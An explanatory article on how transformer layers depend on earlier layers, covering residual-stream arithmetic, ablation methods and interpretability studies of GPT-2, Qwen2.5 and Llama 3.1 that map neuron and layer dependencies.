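# Locality of dependencies between transformer layers

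## How a layer receives the work of earlier layers

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, processes text through a stack of layers. Small models have about a dozen layers and some large ones have around a hundred, and each layer can use the results of all the layers before it. Locality of dependencies is the tendency of a layer to depend more on the layers shortly before it than on those further back. Knittel and Pfister (2026) gave the pattern this name in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, after tracing the inputs of single neurons. Other researchers have studied dependencies between layers by removing layers, by following learned features through a model, and by training models to select which earlier layers to use.

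### The parts of a layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (*Failure by Interference*, 2025). The logits determine the probabilities for the next token.

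Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted average of what it reads from their streams, and adds the result to the current position's stream. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), each head learns a specialised kind of retrieval.

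The feed-forward sublayer handles each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2 model. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its input's entries, using learned weights, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result, called its activation, sets how much of a fixed output vector the neuron adds to the stream.

Transformers also need normalisation, which brings vectors to a standard scale. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Many recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

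*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares two placements of normalisation. The original transformer normalises the stream itself after every addition (post-norm). A pre-norm transformer normalises only the copy that each sublayer reads, and adds the sublayer's output to the stream unnormalised. The paper shows that post-norm models start training with large gradients near the output and need a warm-up phase, while pre-norm models can train without one. Pre-norm has since become the usual choice, though *Peri-LN* (2025) points to Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 as exceptions that normalise a sublayer's output before adding it. This changes the size of what enters the stream, but the stream remains a plain sum.

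### Unrolling the sum

Let $x_l$ be the stream at one position after layer $l$, with the embedding $e$ as $x_0$. In a pre-norm transformer, layer $l$ computes an attention output $a_l$ and a feed-forward output $m_l$:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(x_{l-1})), \qquad m_l = \text{FeedForward}_l(\text{Norm}(x_{l-1} + a_l))$$

$$x_l = x_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

(The attention step also reads the streams at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.) The vector $d_l = a_l + m_l$ is the layer's write. Substituting the same equation for $x_{l-1}$, then for $x_{l-2}$, and so on down to the embedding gives the input to layer $l$:

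$$x_{l-1} = e + d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{l-1}$$

Each layer reads a sum in which every earlier layer's write appears once, with coefficient one, so layer 11 receives layer 1's write with the same weight as layer 10's. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) derived this sum for image-recognition networks, and *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) states that in transformers, pre-norm "gives every previous layer the same weight". Normalisation preserves these proportions because it divides the whole sum by a single number before the layer reads it.

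A plain stack, in which each layer passes its output to the next and nothing else, behaves very differently. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, write out both cases for three layers that each multiply by a matrix. The plain stack computes

$$x_3 = W_3 W_2 W_1 x_0$$

so layer 3 receives only $W_2 W_1 x_0$, and whatever layer 2 discards is gone. Locality here is total and says nothing about what the network has learned. With a residual stream, the input to layer 3 is instead

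$$x_2 = x_0 + W_1 x_0 + W_2 x_0 + W_2 W_1 x_0$$

which contains the write of layer 1 both untouched and as layer 2 has transformed it.

Designs between the two extremes are possible. He and colleagues considered multiplying the stream by a factor $\lambda$ before each addition. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and ten earlier layers, the most recent write arrives at full strength and the oldest at $0.5^9$, or 1/512. Such a network would be local by design, but it trains badly. On an image-recognition test, a 110-layer network had an error of 6.61% with unscaled shortcuts and above 20% with halved ones, which He and colleagues counted as a failure. Post-norm transformers can have a milder form of the same decay, since older writes have been rescaled more times.

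The sum above does not hold as written for some recent models, which do not use fixed coefficients. Attention Residuals, a method from the Kimi team, replaces the sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones and a learned mixing between them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a major model that uses a constrained form of hyper-connections.

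### Reading from a shared stream

Although all writes arrive equally, how much each one affects a given layer depends on the matrices used to write and read it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the description that most later work uses. A layer reads by applying a matrix to the stream, and writes by adding the output of another matrix. Multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives what the paper calls virtual weights, an implied direct connection between the two layers, however many others lie between them. Where the product is near zero, the earlier layer's write has almost no effect on the later layer, even though it is present in that layer's input.

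For a single neuron the picture becomes a formula. Knittel and Pfister write the number that enters a neuron's nonlinear function as

$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s \langle w, u_s \rangle + b$$

where $s$ runs over the embedding and everything that earlier components have written, $u_s$ is a component's output vector, $c_s$ its activation on the current input, $w$ the neuron's reading weights, $b$ a constant, and $Z$ the divisor from normalisation. The distance between layers appears nowhere in it. A component counts for much if it is strongly active and if its output vector points along the neuron's reading weights.

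What a layer writes to the stream also stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, and suggested that one reason is crowding in the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

Any locality that researchers measure in a standard pre-norm model must therefore come from something other than the wiring. Training may have produced reading weights that line up with recent writes, or later layers that cancel older writes. Recent writes may also be larger, as the growth of the stream with depth suggests. Or the pattern may come from how researchers measured it.

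### Direct and total effect

The usual way to measure dependence is to remove what one layer, the source, adds to the residual stream and record how the output of a later layer, the target, changes. This change is called the direct effect if the source's contribution is removed only from the target's input, and the total effect if the layers in between also recompute without it.

A stream with a single number and no normalisation shows the difference. The embedding is 2. Layer 1 adds twice its input, which is 4, and brings the stream to 6. Layer 3 also adds twice its input. The table gives the effect of layer 1 on layer 3 for three versions of layer 2.

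| Layer 2 writes | Output of layer 3, intact | Write of layer 1 removed from layer 3's input only | Layer 1 removed, layer 2 recomputed | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| half its input | 18 | 10 | 6 | −8 | −12 |
| minus half its input | 6 | −2 | 2 | −8 | −4 |
| minus its input | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |

The direct effect is the same in every row because layer 3 reads what layer 1 writes in the same way each time. The total effect also depends on whether layer 2 amplifies, dampens or removes what layer 1 writes. The two measures agree at layer distance one because there is no layer in between. They can differ only at greater distances, so a dependence that falls with distance on one measure may not fall on the other.

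Real models show both kinds of divergence. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed attention and feed-forward sublayers one at a time from a language model with 7 billion parameters and measured the effect on the score of the model's top-scoring next token. When an attention sublayer was removed, a later one often increased its contribution, and late feed-forward sublayers that had been lowering the score lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite case in an 80-layer model answering multiple-choice questions. One head in layer 24 had a large total effect on the answer, nearly all of it through later heads that pick out the correct letter.

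Isolating a direct effect is easy in a transformer because the target's input is a sum. The experimenter subtracts the source's write from that input and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The one complication is that the normalisation divisor depends on the whole stream. Knittel and Pfister keep the divisor at its original value. Lieberum and colleagues do the same for effects on the output, but note that this may fail for components in the last few layers, which account for most of the stream's final size.

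### What to put in place of a removed write

"Removing" a write can mean setting it to zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its average over many inputs. This keeps what is the same across those inputs and removes what the component conveys about the current one. Resample ablation substitutes the activation from a different input. McGrath and colleagues used it with 15 alternative prompts per case.

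The choice between zero ablation and mean ablation affects how strong a dependence looks. Suppose a layer always writes 5 plus a small part that varies between −1 and 1. Setting its write to zero mostly removes the constant, so the layer may seem important on every input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part. The common experiment of skipping a whole layer also sets its write to zero, so its results are not directly comparable with those from mean ablation.

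### Dependency maps and the equal-share baseline

Repeating the measurement for every pair of layers produces a dependency map, a grid with source layers on one axis and target layers on the other. Each cell shows how strongly the target depends on the source. Half of the grid is empty because a layer cannot depend on a later one. Locality appears as a bright band next to the diagonal that fades with distance. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, drew separate maps for total and direct effects. Knittel and Pfister's map instead shows the fraction of each source layer's components they had to keep to preserve the activations of the target's neurons.

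Judging whether a band is bright enough to be meaningful requires knowing what the map would look like if distance made no difference. The equal-share baseline describes that case by assigning the same share to every earlier layer, which is 10% with ten earlier layers and 2% with fifty. A 20% share for the previous layer is therefore twice the baseline in the first case and ten times the baseline in the second.

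Each target layer needs its own baseline. Layer 2 has only one earlier layer, so that layer supplies 100% of the earlier writes. In a 12-layer model with no locality, the previous layer's share still averages 27% over targets 2 to 12, while the single pair at distance eleven has a share of 9%. A curve of average share against distance would therefore slope downwards from arithmetic alone.

### Three claims about adjacent layers

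Descriptions of locality often fail to distinguish three claims of different strength: that adjacent layers supply more than their equal share of what a layer uses, that they supply most of it, and that later layers cannot work without them. Each claim needs its own test, and the experiments in the following sections provide evidence on all three.

An earlier layer can supply more than an equal share of a later layer's input without supplying most of it. If the last of ten earlier layers supplies 25%, it has two and a half times its equal share, but three quarters of the input still comes from elsewhere. Knittel and Pfister report a "disproportionately large share" for the layers immediately before the target, which need not be a majority.

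A large share does not show that a layer is necessary either. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sentences that introduce Mary and John and stop just before naming the person to whom John hands a drink. They identified three attention heads that copy the correct name into the answer. *MURANO* (2026) reports that mean ablation of all three barely changed the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, which went from 3.484 to 3.520. The likely explanation is that backup heads, which Wang and colleagues had already found, take over the copying when the usual heads are missing. Conversely, a layer with a small share may supply something that no other layer does.

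One also cannot learn what a group of adjacent layers contributes by adding up the effects of removing each layer alone. *Accordion* (2026) tested this in a model that runs some of its layers more than once. It removed the repeat writes of three layers separately and then together, and the separate effects did not sum to the joint effect. If two neighbouring layers can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing one will do little harm, but removing both may do a great deal. Showing that later layers cannot work without their neighbours therefore requires removing those neighbours together.

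## Tracing single neurons in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Knittel and Pfister set out to measure how many earlier components a feed-forward neuron depends on. For every feed-forward neuron in five small language models, they ranked the upstream neurons and attention outputs, kept the top few per cent, and replaced the rest with their average values. In most layers, the kept components were enough to tell when the neuron was active. They based their finding of locality on a map of the layers these components belonged to. This locality is a by-product of the ranking, so its meaning depends on what the ranking measures.

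### Splitting a neuron's input into sources

A neuron's pre-activation is the number that enters its nonlinear function. The formula already given for it follows from the definition of layer normalisation. A GPT-2 neuron with learned weights $v$ and bias $b_0$ computes

$$z = \Big\langle v,\ \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{Z} + \beta \Big\rangle + b_0$$

Here $x$ is the stream, $\bar{x}$ and $Z$ are the mean and standard deviation of its entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and shift, $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is a dot product and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The scale, the shift, the weights and the bias no longer change after training, so they merge into one weight vector $w$ and one constant $b$. The vector $w$ is $\gamma \odot v$ with the mean of its entries subtracted, and $b = b_0 + \langle v, \beta \rangle$. The formula becomes

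$$z = \frac{\langle w, x \rangle}{Z} + b$$

Because the stream is a sum of writes, the pre-activation splits into one term per source:

$$z = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\langle w, e \rangle + \langle w, p \rangle + \sum_s c_s \langle w, u_s \rangle\Big) + b$$

The first two terms come from the token embedding $e$ and, in GPT-2, a positional embedding $p$, which encodes the token's position in the text. (Fixed biases in earlier sublayers add one more term, which is the same for every input apart from the division by $Z$.) As before, $c_s$ is the activation of source $s$ and $u_s$ is its output vector.

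These sources are upstream neurons and attention dimensions. An attention head in GPT-2 small condenses what it reads into 64 numbers, multiplies each by its own fixed output vector, and adds the results to the stream. Each number is the activation of one attention dimension, which has an output vector just as a neuron does. Each layer has 12 heads, giving 768 attention dimensions alongside 3,072 neurons. A neuron in the last layer has 43,008 sources, made up of 33,792 neurons and 9,216 attention dimensions, including the 768 attention dimensions in its own layer. A last-layer neuron in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL has 377,600 sources.

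### What the weights alone reveal

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, tried to explain neurons without running the model on any text. It compared the input weights of neurons in GPT-2 small with simple sums of token embeddings and earlier output vectors. The match was measured by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Some neurons had short explanations. For example, the output vectors of two first-layer neurons, with their signs reversed, matched the weights of neuron 2537 in the second layer with a cosine of 0.91, so that neuron responds when the other two are inactive. In the middle layers, 30 to 50% of neurons reached a cosine of at least 0.3, usually with sums of up to 40 vectors.

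However, a match is weak evidence when it comes from a sum of many vectors. Forty mutually perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of only 0.1 with a target add up to a vector with a cosine of 0.63. If GPT-2's roughly 50,000 token embeddings pointed in random directions, more than a hundred of them would reach 0.1 by chance. Adding up such small chance alignments cannot produce a match of 0.91 from only two vectors.

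*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) computed the cosine between the output vector of every neuron in GPT-2 small and the input weights of every neuron in each later layer, about 623 million pairs. The great majority looked like pairs of random directions, but 140,927 had a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, where chance predicts about 14. In 2,066 pairs, the cosine was at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of these strongly aligned pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

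A few alignments are therefore strong and the rest negligible, as expected if neurons depend on few sources. But Wang stresses that alignment shows which connections the weights permit, and that measuring which ones are used requires activations. A source may align well with a neuron and still have nearly the same activation on every input, in which case it provides no information about the current input.

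### The relevance score

Knittel and Pfister's relevance score combines alignment with how much a source's activation varies. It follows from asking how far the pre-activation would move if a source always had its average activation $\bar{c}_s$. On a given token the error is

$$\frac{(c_s - \bar{c}_s)\,\langle w, u_s \rangle}{Z}$$

Squaring this and averaging over many tokens gives, apart from a small discrepancy because $Z$ varies between tokens, the score of source $s$ for neuron $i$:

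$$R_{s \to i} = \langle w_i, u_s \rangle^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(\hat{c}_s), \qquad \hat{c}_s = \frac{c_s}{Z}$$

The dot product is squared because a source that pushes the neuron down matters as much as one that pushes it up. The variance is computed on the normalised activation because a given activation moves the neuron less when the stream as a whole is large.

Three invented sources show how the score can overturn a ranking by alignment.

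| Source | Dot product with the neuron's weights | Variance of normalised activation | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.2 | 4 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Source B has the weakest alignment but the highest score because its activation varies so much. Source C is almost as well aligned as A but hardly varies, so fixing C at its average value changes the neuron's pre-activation little. If the three sources vary independently, their scores add up to the variance of the pre-activation, 0.26. Keeping only B then gives a pre-activation whose correlation with the true one is 0.78 (the square root of 0.16/0.26). Keeping only A gives 0.59, and keeping both gives 0.98.

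The score uses a dot product, which grows with the length of the output vector, so a layer that writes longer vectors will have more high-scoring components even if they are no better aligned. The observed locality may therefore arise because recent layers write longer vectors, a possibility that a later section examines. The score also treats each source separately and does not account for the tendency of some sources to be active together.

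### Keeping only the top-ranked sources

The experiment covered four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a more recent model with 490 million parameters. Knittel and Pfister estimated means and variances on part of the training text of MiniPile and ran the tests on separate MiniPile text. MiniPile is a varied collection drawn from the larger Pile dataset.

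For each neuron they kept a set $K$ of top-ranked sources and applied mean ablation to the rest:

$$\tilde{z} = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\langle w, e \rangle + \langle w, p \rangle + \sum_{s \in K} c_s \langle w, u_s \rangle + \sum_{s \notin K} \bar{c}_s \langle w, u_s \rangle\Big) + b$$

The embeddings always stay in place, and $Z$ keeps its value from the intact run. The change affects only one neuron's input, so the experiment measures direct effects.

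Knittel and Pfister compared the altered pre-activation with the true one by computing their correlation across tokens for each neuron and averaging it over the layer. They also used the AUROC to test how well the altered value still separated cases in which the neuron was clearly active, with an activation above 0.5, from the others. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen active case receives a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

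Correlations and AUROC scores were consistently high when the method kept at least 10% of the sources. At 5%, most layers still had an AUROC above 0.9. Qwen2.5-0.5B varied more from layer to layer than the GPT-2 models did, with better results in its early and late layers than in the middle.

Five per cent is still many sources, about 2,150 for a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small and 18,880 in GPT-2 XL. Far fewer contribute on any one input, because most neurons are inactive most of the time. If 5% of upstream components are active and the neuron depends on 10% of them, only about 0.5% of all sources make a real contribution, or roughly 215 in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Knittel and Pfister checked this by also setting all but the most active 15% or 5% of neurons in each earlier layer to an average inactive value, which hardly changed the AUROC curves. The percentages are upper limits,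 since fewer sources might be enough with a better ranking or one that changed with the input.

### Alignment, variance and random choice

To find out which part of the score accounts for its results, Knittel and Pfister repeated the test in the middle layer of each model, ranking sources by alignment alone, by variance alone, or at random.

Most of the useful information came from alignment. Alignment alone did almost as well as the full score in GPT-2 small, large and XL. In GPT-2 medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the full score was visibly better, especially when the method kept few sources. Knittel and Pfister suggest that activation variances are less uniform in these two models, so knowing them adds more. Variance alone did markedly worse in every model. It ranks sources the same way for every target neuron, so it can identify generally active components but not the ones that a particular neuron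 reads from.

Selecting 25% of the sources at random lowered the AUROC to between roughly 0.7 and 0.86, so the upstream components are not so redundant that any quarter of them would suffice. Some sources matter more than others to a given neuron, and the score identifies many of those that matter.

The success of the alignment ranking means that a neuron's preferences can largely be read from the weights. Write size may still matter, because the alignment ranking also uses dot products, which favour longer output vectors.

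### Applying the masks in every layer

Small errors in single neurons might add up to a large error in the model's output. To test this, Knittel and Pfister applied all the neuron-specific masks at once, in every feed-forward sublayer, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Some increase in perplexity is inevitable because errors in one layer affect the next. Knittel and Pfister looked for the point at which perplexity began to rise faster and the relevance score lost its advantage over the variance-only ranking.

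| Model | Parameters | Layers | Share of sources kept when the advantage shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | between 10% and 5% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | around 15% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | around 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 490 million | 24 | between 25% and 15% |

The relevance-based masks left perplexity almost unchanged above these levels, but random masks caused a notable loss even when they removed only a quarter of the connections.

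The larger GPT-2 models needed a larger share of their sources. Their neurons may have more widely spread dependencies, but these models also have more layers over which errors can compound, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Qwen2.5-0.5B needed a much larger share than GPT-2 medium, which has the same number of layers. In Qwen, unlike GPT-2, a neuron's output is the product of a nonlinear gate and a second, linear reading of the stream. The single-neuron tests altered only the gate's input, but the whole-model test masked both inputs, so errors in one multiplied errors in the other. The higher share therefore need not mean that Qwen's neurons depend on more sources.

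This test is the paper's best evidence that the selected sources support the model's predictions, not just the activations of individual neurons. None of the three rankings takes distance into account, so the test does not compare near sources with distant ones, and the evidence on distance comes entirely from the map.

### Where the selected sources come from

Knittel and Pfister's dependency map uses a retention of 15%. For each source layer, it shows separate fractions for neurons and attention dimensions, averaged over the target layer's neurons.

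The equal-share baseline for this map is 15% in every cell. The method keeps 15% of all upstream components for each neuron, so the average fraction across sources, weighted by source size, must be 15%. This baseline is the same for every target layer, so arithmetic alone doesn't produce a downward slope here, as it does in shares of the total.

A bright band next to the diagonal can appear even when most dependencies come from further back. In a hypothetical example, a target has ten earlier layers of equal size, and the method keeps 40% of the components in the nearest layer, 25% in the next and about 10.6% in each of the other eight. The nearest layer is far above the baseline but supplies only 27% of the selected components, while the eight most distant layers together supply 57%.

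In the actual map, the layers immediately before the target typically contribute well above the baseline. This supports the weakest of the three claims about adjacent layers, that they supply more than an equal share. Knittel and Pfister don't summarize the excess in a single figure, such as the average fraction at distance one. Their result therefore doesn't show whether the nearest layers supply a majority, and the size of the effect is hard to compare with other experiments.

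The pattern varies between source layers, and it differs between neurons and attention outputs. Some source layers contribute heavily to many targets, and Knittel and Pfister suggest that some layers act as information hubs. In the GPT-2 models, layers in the upper half tend to contribute to a broad range of later layers, while those in the lower half contribute mainly to nearby layers. However, all the targets of an upper-half layer are within half the model's depth of it, so its broad contribution does not necessarily span long distances.

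A hub can also be mistaken for locality when it lies just before a target. Wang gives an example from the weights of GPT-2 small, involving five induction heads in the sixth, seventh and eighth layers. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated passage by finding the token that followed the current one last time. Of the 200 neurons most strongly coupled to each head, between 76 and 142 were in the fifth layer, while an even split across the earlier layers would give 29 to 40. This looks like a preference for the nearest layer when the head is in the sixth layer, but the fifth layer is three layers away from a head in the eighth. Comparing one source layer's coupling across all its targets shows whether a hub or locality better describes the pattern.

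Feed-forward sublayers in Qwen2.5-0.5B generally draw more on attention outputs than those in GPT-2, particularly in the early and middle parts of the model. This comparison is less reliable than one between neurons in two layers, because an attention dimension is a somewhat arbitrary unit. Wang points out that one can rotate a head's internal coordinates without changing anything it writes to the residual stream. But the rotation would change the activations and output vectors of the individual dimensions, and therefore how many pass the 15% cut-off. Neurons cannot be rotated this way because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

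The number of components needed for a task can depend heavily on the choice of unit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest sets of components that could carry out a grammatical task in Llama 3.1 8B. Sets of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than sets of entries from the feed-forward output vector, although both describe the same sublayer.

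Another limitation is that the map counts components and does not add up their influence. A source that barely makes the cut-off counts as much as one with a hundred times its score. If a neuron had a hundred nearby sources with a score of 0.01 each and five distant ones with a score of 1 each, the map would look local, even though the distant sources had five times the combined score and accounted for most of the variation in the neuron's input. Weighting each selected component by its relevance score would show whether most of the influence is local, at least for direct inputs.

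Distant layers may also influence a neuron indirectly, through nearby layers that pass on or transform their results. For example, an attention dimension in the tenth layer may carry information that the second layer wrote at an earlier position in the text. The map assigns this information to the tenth layer because the analysis does not trace how each source's activation arose.

### The first layer and the embeddings

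The method selected almost no components of the first attention sublayer in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-0.5B. A feed-forward neuron in the second layer of GPT-2 medium has three groups of sources: 1,024 attention dimensions in the first layer, 4,096 neurons in the first layer, and 1,024 attention dimensions in its own layer. If the method selects nothing from the first attention sublayer, it must select an average of 18% of the other two groups to reach the same total. For a target in the last layer, the same omission raises the average for the other sources only to about 15.1%. A slight excess near an early target on the map is therefore not evidence of locality.

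The first attention sublayer is still important. When Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *First Attentions Last*, removed GPT-2's attention sublayers one at a time, losing the first raised perplexity far more than losing any later one. They also trained models in which every later feed-forward sublayer directly receives the first attention output instead of the attention output from its own layer. These models predicted text better than the standard design, so feed-forward sublayers can use the first attention output well if they are trained with it from the start.

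The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. When Kim and colleagues removed a sublayer, every later layer had to work without it, including the other attention sublayers. Knittel and Pfister measured only what reaches feed-forward neurons directly. Wang found that in the weights of GPT-2 small, the heads of the first layer align strongly with the heads of the last two layers and with the output matrix, which suggests a route that Knittel and Pfister's map would miss. Removing a sublayer also takes away its average output, which mean ablation leaves in place.

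The first feed-forward sublayer depends mainly on the embeddings. Its only other sources are the attention dimensions of its own layer, and keeping just 1% of these, about eight in GPT-2 small, only mildly reduced the match with the true activations. Working from the weights, Knittel and colleagues could match more than 80% of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small with a cosine of at least 0.5, mostly using token embeddings. The tokens listed for one neuron included first names such as Chris, Kevin and Jeff, and those for another included the names of news organisations. By contrast, Wang reports that the first-layer heads align with the neurons of their own layer less than chance would predict.

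It is harder to tell how much later layers depend on the embeddings. In Wang's analysis, alignment between neurons and the token embeddings increases with depth. The share of neurons aligned above chance minus the share aligned below chance rises from 8% in the first layer of GPT-2 small to 88% in the last. Taken at face value, this means that later layers depend more on the embeddings, even though the embeddings are their most distant source.

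A late neuron aligned with a token's vector may instead respond to a prediction forming in the residual stream, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible next tokens. Knittel and colleagues suggest that the last layer strengthens or weakens existing predictions in this way. The weights alone don't show whether a neuron reads the original token or a recent prediction of it.

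Knittel and Pfister's map does not resolve this either, because the method always keeps the embeddings and leaves them out of the count. The map therefore shows how dependence is distributed among layers, but not how much of a neuron's input comes directly from the embeddings.

### Attention heads as targets

All the targets in this experiment are feed-forward neurons. Attention heads read from the same residual stream, but they use it to determine both which positions to attend to and what to copy, so their dependencies may follow a different pattern.

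The evidence from the weights is mixed. Wang selected unusually strong connections between pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and counted them by distance. Of the possible pairs at distance one, 6.4% had such a connection. The share stayed near 6% up to distance five and then rose to 12.5% at distance eleven, which is the opposite of locality. But the selection compares each pair with other pairs at the same distance, so the rise shows that exceptional pairs are more common among distant heads, not that distant heads are more strongly connected overall.

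When Wang instead compared pairs of heads with a fixed chance level, much of the strong coupling was between heads in the third to seventh layers and heads one to three layers later. The exception was the first layer, whose heads aligned less than chance with those of the next seven layers and strongly with those of the last two. This model evidently has both local and long-range connections between heads. Neither count measures how much information passes along these connections, and adapting Knittel and Pfister's test to heads would require tracking changes in attention patterns as well as in outputs.

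### Whether the selected sources are necessary

Knittel and Pfister say they have shown that the selected sources are sufficient, not that they are necessary. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines a set of components as necessary if removing it from the model also removes the behaviour.

Redundancy of the kind seen in GPT-2 small's backup heads can occur even in the input to a single neuron. Suppose two upstream neurons always have the same activation, and both have a dot product of 0.5 with the target's weights. If nothing else varies, keeping either one gives a pre-activation that varies half as much as the true one but is perfectly correlated with it, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. By this measure, either neuron is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If one were in the previous layer and the other far back, the nearer one would rank first if its output vector were even slightly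 longer.

Testing necessity means removing the top-ranked components and keeping the rest. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for the connections a model uses to process whether something is animate. The researchers removed progressively larger sets of the highest-ranked connections from the full model and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size. They also deleted the whole set and searched again for connections that could take over, but found no strong backup. A similar test of locality would mean-ablate a neuron's selected sources in the previous layer, then an equal number of its selected sources in a distant layer, and compare both with random removals. Without such a test, the map cannot support the claim that later layers need their neighbours to work.

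### Larger models

The largest model in the experiment has 1.5 billion parameters, and Knittel and Pfister leave open whether the sparsity persists in much larger or instruction-tuned models. Arora and colleagues' results on Llama 3.1 8B are partial evidence that it does. They tested whether the model would choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are". The model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb when they mean-ablated all but about 200 neurons, and lost almost all of it when they removed only those 200.

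Arora and colleagues also ranked the connections between neurons, starting from the 1,000 neurons most important for the task. About 100,000 connections preserved more than 80% of the preference. Ranking connections by their direct effect worked better than including effects through other neurons, which somewhat supports Knittel and Pfister's decision to study direct inputs.

Still, needing few neurons for one grammatical task does not show that each neuron has few sources across all kinds of text. A neuron might use a handful of inputs for verb agreement and many others elsewhere. The Llama results also do not break connections down by layer distance, so they extend the evidence for sparse dependencies, but not for local ones, to a larger model.

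## Removing one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

Csordás and colleagues removed one layer at a time and recorded how much the write of every later layer changed. They wanted to know whether deep models use their extra layers to build on earlier results or only spread the same computation over more steps. Their models were much larger than those of Knittel and Pfister, who studied the inputs of single neurons in models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Distance between layers was not the main question for Csordás and colleagues, but their maps are directly relevant to locality because they contain a value for every pair of layers.

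### The skip-a-layer procedure

The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record the residual stream after every layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, but skip the source layer $s$ by passing the stream on unchanged. All later layers recompute from the altered stream.
3. For each later layer $l$, compare its write in the two runs.

With $d_l$ for the write in the intact run and $\tilde d_l$ for the write in the altered run, the relative change is

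$$C(s, l) = \frac{\lVert d_l - \tilde d_l \rVert}{\lVert d_l \rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. A value of 0 means that the target layer writes exactly what it wrote before. A value of 1 means that the change is as long as the original write, which happens, for example, when the write disappears. Values can exceed 1, and a write that reverses its direction gives 2.

This is a total effect, because the layers in between recompute their outputs. In the single-number example from the first section, where layer 2 writes half its input, skipping layer 1 changes layer 3's output from 18 to 6, a relative change of 0.67. Removing layer 1's write only from layer 3's input, leaving layer 2's write unchanged, gives a relative change of 0.44.

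The main experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, and ten random problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Earlier studies had found that removing layers has little effect on a model's performance on most tasks but harms it on maths, so maths seemed the most likely place to find layers that build on each other. The 80 layers form 3,160 pairs of source and target.

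Each pair has a separate value for every token. Csordás and colleagues kept only the largest value over all tokens and prompts, reasoning that a model may need some of its later layers only rarely. The colour scale of their total-effect maps stops at 1, so changes of 1 and 3 look the same.

### The first and second half of the model

Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changed much of what later layers added to the residual stream, while skipping one in the second half had far less effect on the layers after it.

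The contrast between the two halves of the model appears on a dependency map as stripes, the pattern that would result if a source layer's influence depended only on its depth and was the same for every target. Influence that depended only on distance would instead form bands parallel to the diagonal. A layer near the top of the model generally changes more when a first-half layer is removed than when one of its neighbours is, which is the opposite of locality.

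This is weaker evidence against locality than it seems, because total effects are biased towards distant sources. A change at the source can reach the target directly or through any combination of the layers in between. At layer distance $D$ there are $D-1$ such layers, so there are $2^{D-1}$ possible routes, which means one for adjacent layers and 512 at distance ten.

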